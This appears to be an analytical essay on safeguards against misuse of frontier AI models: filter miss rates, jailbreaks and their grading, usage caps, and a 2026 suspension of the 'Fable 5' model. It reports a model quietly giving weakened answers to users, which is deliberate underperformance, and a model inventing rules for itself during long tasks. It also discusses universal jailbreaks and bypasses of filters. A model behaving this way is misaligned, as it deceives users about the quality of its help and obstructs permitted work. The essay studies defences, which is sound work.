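Each version had roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the last doubling added less than a third as much credibility as the previous one. About 77% of the gain between the 355-million version and the full model had arrived by August. If harm followed credibility, holding back the full model after that point prevented very little, and OpenAI gave the small difference as one reason for releasing it. (Harm could have followed something else, such as how much usable text a propagandist could produce in an hour, which the survey didn't measure.)

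In August 2019, two computer science graduates published a free replica of the full-size GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. From then on, withholding the original could only stop people who didn't know about the replica or couldn't use it.

OpenAI had published the parameters, so it could not withdraw any stage of the release. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so it can change a fallback quickly. This makes it easier to start with a wide filter and narrow it later, and to undo a change that turns out badly.

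### Weakening answers without telling the user

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. It covered requests about developing frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic feared that helping with this work would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

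According to the original system card, Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic has since removed this wording, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves it. The methods for weakening the answers included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

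After strong criticism, Anthropic withdrew the hidden version within days. These requests now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. The company told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

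Hiding a limit does have an advantage against attackers. Attackers who see a notice know at once that an attempt has failed, so they can reword the request and try again. Someone who receives a quietly weakened answer might spend weeks on it before noticing. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, which partly addresses the problem of retries by making it more expensive to test the filters repeatedly.

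The harm to everyone else is much greater, though. mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users who are wrongly refused can see the block and find another way, but those wrongly given a weakened answer can't tell. Anthropic's examples also describe techniques that people use to train small models for their own products, so a classifier could easily mistake their work for frontier work. In medicine or engineering, a bad answer presented as the model's best could itself cause harm. Hiding the limit also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the filter is wrong.

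Some users were still suspicious after the policy ended, and in November they complained that Claude was obstructing long machine learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). He attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution, saying that Claude made up rules for itself during long tasks and kept them after they had stopped being useful. That may well be the whole explanation, but users who know that Anthropic once secretly weakened answers have less reason to accept it.

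With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limited some of these abilities during training. The company says the model is roughly equal to Opus 5.5 at tasks such as improving the design of language models, and that related skills such as programming did not get worse. A jailbreak cannot recover an ability the model never acquired, so this limit doesn't depend on a classifier detecting the request. But Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model, so Anthropic cannot restore the missing ability for vetted users by switching off a filter.

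## Filters that stop most but not all misuse

A fallback protects only against requests that the classifiers catch. Suppose they catch 99% of harmful requests. That would remove 99% of the harm if every attacker asked once and gave up, but someone who wants an answer badly enough will ask again.

### Repeated tries

If a filter misses a share s of harmful requests and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

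1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When one answer is enough to do the damage, a filter that blocks 99% of this person's requests removes only 37% of the harm.

When an attacker can make 100 tries, most of a filter's benefit comes from the last percentage point of requests blocked. A filter that blocks 90% of requests will almost certainly let at least one through, so it is barely better than no filter. Raising the block rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the attacker's chance of success from 63% to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore appears only above a threshold block rate, which rises with the number of tries. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries against the 99.9% filter again has a 63% chance of success.

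Now suppose that each blocked try also carries a chance d of a permanent ban. Every try ends in success, a ban or another try, so the chance of succeeding before a ban, however long the attacker keeps going, is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, a user who keeps trying has about a 9% chance (0.01 / 0.109) of getting a request through before being banned.

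| Filter | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 99%, no bans | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Blocks 99.5%, no bans | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Blocks 99.9%, no bans | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Blocks 99%, 10% chance of a ban per block | 6% | 9% | 9% |

A better block rate only delays success for someone who keeps trying, while bans limit their chance of ever succeeding. Over 100 tries, adding bans to the 99% filter reduces the chance of success about as much as cutting the filter's misses tenfold. Once bans are in place, halving the misses or doubling the chance of a ban would each lower the 9% chance of success to about 5%.

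The ceiling holds only if a banned attacker cannot open another account. At these rates an account lasts about nine tries on average, so an attacker with ten accounts gets about 92 tries and succeeds 62% of the time. Bans do nothing to stop an attacker who can open new accounts freely.

Small chances of a ban also add up for honest users. If 5% of a user's sessions triggered Fable 5's classifiers, and each trigger carried a 10% chance of a ban, that user would have a 63% chance of losing the account within 200 sessions. A developer therefore can't sensibly ban people for single flags, and needs a record of what they do over time. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false alarms.

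The assumption that tries are independent could be wrong in either direction. If the filter always catches some people's requests and always misses other people's, trying again doesn't help, so one attacker in a hundred gets through on the first try and the others never do. Attackers who learn something from each block will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Many kinds of misuse also need more than one answer. An attacker who needs three answers and makes 100 tries against the 99% filter gets all three about 8% of the time without bans and less than 0.1% of the time with bans. So bans are very effective against long projects, unless the attacker finds a single method that gets every request past the filter.

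### When one person's success becomes everyone's

A universal jailbreak lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. AISI's experts found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test.

Such jailbreaks can be very rare and still matter. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week in February 2025 when Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its filters. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams earned rewards, one of them for a universal jailbreak. By most measures the filters did well, but if criminals had found that universal jailbreak and published it, others could have used it no matter how many participants had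 failed.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If anyone who finds it keeps it secret, one person gets through the filter on average. If anyone who finds it publishes it, all 1,000 get through as long as at least one person finds it. The chance of that is 63.2%, so 632 people get through on average, even though the filter is just as hard to beat.

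Halving access reduces harm by more than half in this situation. With 500 people looking, the chance that anyone finds the jailbreak falls to 39%, and only 500 people are left to use it. The average number of people who get through falls from 632 to 197, a reduction of 69%. Once the jailbreak is published, though, halving access removes only half the harm, because 500 people get through instead of 1,000.

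A filter that rarely fails, but fails for every attacker at once, can be safer than one that regularly lets a few through. Suppose 1,000 attackers try each year and, on average, ten succeed. The filter might let through about ten every year, or it might stop all of them for 99 years and fail completely in the hundredth. For fraud, the average loss is the same. For a pandemic pathogen, where the first success does most of the damage, the filter that fails once a century is much safer. Publishing a way around a filter is dangerous because it raises the average number of successes as well as making them happen together.

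How long people can use a jailbreak depends on how fast the developer notices and fixes it, which is why Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards that suddenly fail. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and pays researchers who report them. Both practices detect the method rather than the person using it, so they protect against attackers the developer has never seen.

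### Layers that fail together

Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers, and later searches for patterns of misuse, an approach it calls defence in depth. No layer is perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

How much extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same requests. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing. In the table's middle case, all the layers share a weakness that lets 2% of requests through, and their other misses are independent.

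| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | 2% pass every layer | Same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10% |

As filters are added, even a small weakness shared by all of them soon accounts for most of the misuse that gets through. With three filters, this weakness makes the amount that gets through about twenty times the figure obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates, and a fourth filter hardly reduces it.

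Refusal training and classifiers both depend on what a conversation appears to be about, so a misleading request that gets past one may well get past the other. Identity checks and DNA order screening use different evidence, so their failures are more likely to be independent. To find out, a developer has to attack all the layers at once and count the attempts that succeed, because testing each layer separately doesn't show how often they fail together.

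Some filters that look like two layers of protection work as only one. If Fable 5's two-stage cyber filter blocks a request only when both stages flag it, the stages' miss rates add instead of multiplying, so two stages that each miss 1% of harmful requests together miss about 2%. The second stage helps by reducing false alarms.

It may be impossible to build filters that stop all misuse. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Consistent with this, Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found a way past every system it had tested by December 2025. But the harm depends mostly on how long it takes to find a way past the guardrails, which the proof doesn't establish.

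### The suspension of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. One of Anthropic's partners found that the model complied with none of the harmful single requests it received, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

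These are good results, but people soon spend far more than 1,000 hours trying to jailbreak a popular product. If finding a universal jailbreak took 10,000 hours on average, testers would miss it nine times out of ten in 1,000 hours, while users would almost certainly find it in 50,000 hours of attempts after release. Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

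Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A different report worried the US government. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government saw this as a way to get Mythos-level capabilities out of the public model.

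On 12 June, the US government used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to justify a recall, no developer could release new models.

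The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber filters off. A way past Fable 5's filters could give those users nothing new, so the Amazon report alone can't explain that part of the order. Mythos 5 also returned first. The government approved access to it for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose licensing again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

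#### Did the bypass add any danger?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7. All eight models the company tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk from the outputs in the Amazon report was roughly zero, because an attacker could have got them elsewhere.

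That doesn't show what else the technique could have done. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), says the test code contained publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted. If every model can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show the most a model can do. To show the technique was harmless, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the examples in the report.

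Anthropic calls the bypass minor because its filter blocks clearly dangerous requests and also a wide band of probably harmless ones, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a filter rates requests from 0 to 100 for danger, real harm begins at 70, and a jailbreak makes any request look 15 points safer. If the filter blocks everything from 70 upwards, the jailbreak gets requests with true ratings as high as 84 through. If it blocks from 50, nothing above 64 gets through, so the jailbreak works but releases nothing harmful. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests between 50 and 70. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, at first, a user could be switched to the weaker model just for asking what protein is.

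The independent views mostly favour Anthropic. Moussouris, who has discussed reviewing parts of the Amazon report, wrote that what it showed "is not a guardrail bypass" and that defenders need this kind of help every day. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

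The government's evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account, from a post announcing the end of its dispute with the evaluators' own department. The assessment is also compatible with the government's worry, because a filter can be extremely strong on average and still have a serious gap.

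Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified this figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong. If each try is independent, a 1% miss rate would let a persistent user through fairly soon, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. If the technique really added no danger, the classifier disrupts legitimate users' work without preventing any harm.

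The government could still have had a reason to suspend the models first and investigate afterwards. Suppose the suspension cost users $200 million, and a real universal jailbreak would have done $10 billion of damage in the same weeks. Suspension would be worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak was real exceeded 2%. However, running the reported examples through a few public models is quick, and Anthropic says it had found by 12 June that other models could identify the same flaws. Once the government had that evidence, it should have considered a real universal jailbreak much less likely, and each further day of suspension was harder to justify.

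### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It published a draft scale in *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework*, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered on 3 July. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up four scores:

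- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero.

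If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the total but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when no quick repair exists or when a single output is dangerous enough on its own.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have scored high, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it. Capability gain is therefore close to marginal risk and has the same weakness. If jailbreaks of several companies' models all unlock the same dangerous ability, each jailbreak adds little and scores low, even though the total harm may be large.

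Harm is the product of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done. Adding the scores is consistent with this because the levels are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves. The rule about zero gain also fits, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing causes no extra harm however many people use it.

The scale measures the technique much more than the harm. Capability gain gives some indication of the chance of success, and ease and discoverability give some indication of how many people will try. The scale accounts for the damage from each success mainly by mentioning severe consequences in the description of the highest capability score and by letting assessors raise the total. It doesn't account for how many people want to carry out the attack.

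A scale that gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that help experts could also misjudge total harm. If a jailbreak raises the chance of success by five percentage points for each of ten experts, it adds half a successful attack on average. If another raises it by a tenth of a point for each of 10,000 novices, it adds ten. The expert jailbreak is worse only if an expert's success does more than twenty times as much damage as a novice's. That may often be true in cybersecurity, but it is an assumption built into the scale.

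The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises a different objection: the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. It cites research on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which found that choosing which flaws to repair by severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score does not measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The newsletter also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. Its author belongs to the group behind a rival scoring system, but the objection is still reasonable.

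On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique disputed in June had no capability gain and was CJS-0, while on the government's description it gave the public Mythos-level capabilities and might have been near the top of the scale. A shared scale would not have resolved the dispute, but it could have turned it into a test that both sides could run in a few days, by trying the technique on flaws that no other public model can find.

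## Limits on how much a user can do

Developers can cap a user's requests, spending or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Unlike a filter, a cap applies whatever a request is about, so it also slows down someone whose jailbreak nobody has noticed. How much harm a cap prevents depends on how harm grows with use.

### Four relations between use and harm

The harm from fraud messages grows roughly in proportion to the number sent. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, a criminal who sends 100,000 a month defrauds ten people, and a cap of 50,000 reduces that to five. The cap prevents less harm if the criminal can identify likely victims and writes to them first.

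People can copy information, so a user may need only one answer, and lowering the limit from 100 requests to 50 doesn't stop them from getting it. A lower limit does help if a filter blocks most of the requests. If the filter misses 1% of them, cutting an attacker's tries from 100 to 50 lowers the chance of getting an answer from 63% to 39%. But if the limit is daily, the attacker can make the other 50 tries the next day.

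Searching for software flaws has diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points, and halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only to about 25%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, likewise usually draws an AI agent's score as leveling off as spending rises, more sharply than a person's does.

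Long autonomous attacks may achieve nothing below a minimum amount of use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, in one simulated attack on a company network, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If that is the true minimum, cutting a user's allowance from 50 million to 25 million tokens would prevent the whole attack, but cutting it from 100 million to 50 million might not.

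| How harm grows with use | Example | With full use | With a 50% cap | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each use adds harm | Fraud messages | 10 victims | 5 victims | 50% |
| One answer is enough | Information that people can copy | Attacker gets it | Attacker gets it | 0% |
| Diminishing returns | Search for a flaw with 50 million tokens | 30% chance | 25% chance | 18% |
| Minimum amount, low allowance | Attack needing 30 million tokens, allowance of 50 million | Possible | Impossible | 100% |
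| Minimum amount, high allowance | Same attack, allowance of 100 million | Possible | Possible | Little or none |

The same activity can fit different rows at different computing budgets. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, estimated by eye that at low budgets, the length of task some models can complete grows with at least the fifth power of the computing used. At the fifth power, halving the budget would cut the length of those tasks to about a thirty-second. At high budgets, models gain much less from extra computing. A tight cap can therefore be very effective even where a generous one would have almost no effect.

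The effect of a cap also depends on whether the attacker wants one particular target. In AISI's example, using all 50 million tokens on one target gives a 30% chance of success. If the same rates applied to real targets, an attacker who would accept any victim could use 2 million on each of 25 targets and expect 1.25 successes. Halving the allowance would halve that number, because the attacker would have to leave out half the targets. A cap therefore does more to protect the public from indiscriminate attackers than to protect an organisation that someone has singled out.

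### Measurements on simulated networks

An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the attack in three of ten tries, each with 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The model was still making progress when the tokens ran out, so a larger allowance would probably have helped.

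AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. If tries are independent, these success rates show how a cap on attempts would change a user's chance of finishing at least once.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success, at 30% per try | At 60% per try |
|---|---|---|
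| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99.9% |

For the earlier version of the model, halving the limit from ten attempts to five would lower the attacker's chance of success by only about a seventh. For the newer one it would make almost no difference. To cut the chance substantially, a developer would have to allow only one or two attempts. (Ten tries is a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and at 7%, going from ten attempts to five would remove about 41% of the risk.)

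Newer models have made even a limit of one attempt ineffective on a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A cap on attempts helps only when a model can succeed but often fails.

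Caps on tokens or spending could still stop such runs, but developers would have to keep lowering the caps. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of $200 per run would have stopped at least half of the older model's runs and allowed at least half of the newer one's.

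Spending limits would also have to be low by commercial standards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that people can use without any developer's cap, cost an estimated $1.19, though it made less progress.

AISI also estimated how token budgets affect performance on shorter cyber tasks. It measured the tasks by how long they take a human expert, and looked for the length that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. Reversing that increase would cut tokens by 95% and task length by about 86%. A cap that strict would clearly matter, but an attacker could still use the models for tasks that take an expert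 two hours.

More tokens help less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared models' scores at different token budgets on tests from software engineering to medicine. On the medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model can't immediately check its advice about laboratory work in this way, so a moderate cap on tokens might reduce the quality of that advice only slightly.

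#### What defenders would change

The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. A configuration error also let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

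Defenders who shut intruders out could make a cap on attempts redundant, much as account bans do. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the attacker succeeds about 46% of the time whether the developer allows five attempts or ten.

A limit on speed could become more useful, however. With an allowance of 10 million tokens a day, an attack that takes 73 million would last more than a week instead of 15 hours. If defenders are monitoring the network, they have several more days to notice the attack; otherwise, the limit only slows the attacker down. The attacker may still do harm before the last step, since stealing files might not require full control of the network.

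### Accounts, people and heavy users

Developers usually count use by account, but an attacker can have more than one. Under the limit of 10 million tokens a day, eight accounts could supply the tokens for a 73-million-token attack in one day. The attacker would have to move the work between accounts, which should often be possible. McFadyen and colleagues kept long runs going by replacing earlier parts of the record with a summary the model wrote, and an attacker could pass a similar summary from one account to the next. For fraud messages, the accounts wouldn't need to share anything.

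To cap use per person, a developer must know which accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks help, although criminals can use stolen identities or recruit other people. A company with a thousand honest employees would get too little access if the developer treated it as a single user.

Heavy legitimate users will often reach a cap before an attacker does. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that securing a system now means spending more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. Suppose a software company wants to check 1,000 components with 50 million tokens each, or 50 billion in total. An attacker can choose one component and spend 50 million. A cap of 25 million would halve the attacker's search, but the company could only half-check one of its 1,000 components.

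The defender could ask for an exemption, and a developer could make the cap depend on risk. With Astra, OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity help to accounts it considers higher-risk. It could apply tighter usage limits to the same accounts, or count only requests that a classifier flags. Either would spare most heavy users, but the cap wouldn't limit attackers whom the risk assessment or classifier missed.

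Most existing usage limits seem to be based on price and computing capacity, not on estimates of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, describes them as an allowance and says customers can do more within it because the new models need fewer tokens. A fixed token cap therefore allows more work whenever a model becomes more efficient. Customers can often buy a larger allowance, too. Such limits may prevent some misuse, but nobody chose them to fall below the amount that a dangerous task requires.

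### Defenders with limited time

A modest cap can prevent a lot of harm if defenders are close to overloaded. Suppose a security team can resolve μ incidents a week and λ arrive. If incidents arrive at random, and the time needed to resolve one varies randomly too (exponentially, in the standard model), the mean time from arrival to resolution is

1 / (μ − λ)

The delay depends on the team's spare capacity. For a team that can resolve 100 incidents a week:

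| Incidents per week | Mean time to resolution | Incidents open at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 1 |
| 75 | 6.7 hours | 3 |
| 85 | 11.2 hours | 5.7 |
| 95 | 33.6 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 168 hours | 99 |

If incidents fall from 95 to 85, spare capacity triples from 5 to 15, which cuts the delay to a third. At 100 or more incidents, the backlog keeps growing.

Suppose the team would face 75 incidents a week without AI, and AI adds another 20. A cap that halves the AI attacks cuts the total from 95 to 85. If each incident does damage at a steady rate until the team resolves it, as when an intruder keeps copying files, total damage is proportional to the number of open incidents. That number would be 3 without AI, and the cap lowers it from 19 to 5.7. Halving the AI attacks therefore removes 83% of the harm that AI adds.

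A team with more spare time benefits less from the cap. If it faced 30 incidents without AI and 50 with it, halving the increase would remove 58% of the added damage. If all the damage happened the moment an attack succeeded, as when a victim sends money to a fraudster, the queue wouldn't matter and the cap would remove half of the added damage. Real teams also handle the most serious incidents first, so a long average delay does less damage than the formula suggests.

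Repairs can also form a queue. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix software flaws within hours, not days. A mean delay of 34 hours is too long to meet that advice, but 11 hours might be short enough.

But the cap shortens the delay only if it reduces incidents by more than it reduces the defenders' capacity. Suppose the team relies on the same AI system, so the cap cuts incidents from 95 to 85 but also cuts the team's capacity from 100 to 90. The spare capacity would still be 5, and the delay would not change. If capacity fell below 90, the delay would grow even though there were fewer attacks.

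### When attackers and defenders both do more

A cap that applies to every user can also increase the number of flaws attackers can exploit. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment on both sides may favour attack at first and defence later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding that, in cybersecurity, a small increase in investment tends to benefit the attacker when total investment is low.

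A simple example shows how the advantage could change sides. A program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defenders fix every flaw they find. The attackers can then use the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which on average number

20 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that attackers can use |
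|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 |

If a cap reduced both sides' chances from 40% to 20%, the number of usable flaws would fall by a third. If it reduced them from 90% to 45%, the number would rise from 1.8 to almost 5, because the defenders would miss many flaws they would have found without the cap. In this example, halving both sides' chances increases the danger whenever they start above two thirds.

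*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, however, that this result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers find 90% of 20 flaws and a neglectful company finds 10%, attackers can use about 16. A cap that halves both rates reduces that to between eight and nine, so it protects this company even though it would endanger a diligent one.

Defence may never catch up in some fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. It also says that even a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase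 it. Capping every user is less likely to backfire in such fields, but it may also achieve less if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

### Britain's limits on painkiller packs

Researchers have studied the effects of a quantity limit in another field, the sale of painkillers. In September 1998, the UK restricted how much paracetamol shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack, to reduce deaths and illness from poisoning. The rules also covered aspirin, to stop people switching to it.

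Deaths in England and Wales from paracetamol poisoning averaged 212 a year in the six years before the restrictions on pack size and 154 a year in the six years after, a fall of 27%. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) give these figures in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, a commentary on *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* by Morgan and colleagues. Because deaths might have been falling anyway, Morgan and colleagues tested whether the fall differed from wider trends in fatal poisoning. They confirmed that deaths had fallen, but found little evidence that the restrictions were the cause.

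Other researchers are more favourable to limits on pack size. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* describes apparent benefits in England and Wales, including smaller overdoses, fewer liver transplants and fewer deaths. It also reports that some commentators dispute these benefits and that there were no such effects in Scotland. Ireland set stricter limits in 2001, and calls to its poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller over the next two years.

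*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* links the 1998 rules to fewer deaths in both the short and the longer term. But it also estimates, from 2004 to 2024 data, that paracetamol overdoses still led to about 50,000 hospital visits a year in England. If the rules did save lives, they may have done so more by making overdoses less dangerous than by making them rare.

This doesn't tell us much about planned attacks. In earlier interviews with overdose survivors, most had thought about it only very briefly beforehand, and had often taken tablets already at home. Having less within reach can protect someone in a short crisis, because the crisis may pass before they look for more. An attacker who has worked on a project for months can wait for tomorrow's allowance or open another account. Unlike tablets, information can also be copied and reused. The closest parallel in AI is probably impulsive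 misuse, such as harassment, where someone who reaches a limit might lose interest before it resets.

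## Release to vetted users only, and the time it buys

A cap on use slows a hospital's security team as much as it slows a criminal. Vetting is meant to tell them apart. By June 2026, the leading developers were converging on selling their most capable cyber models only to customers they had chosen, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### The restricted releases of 2026

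On 7 April Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source code. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare better represented than before (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

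A week later the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with its cyber abilities blocked. So most of what Mythos could do stayed restricted for nine weeks. After that, only the dangerous abilities stayed restricted, except from 12 June to 1 July, when the government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept Fable 5 offline.

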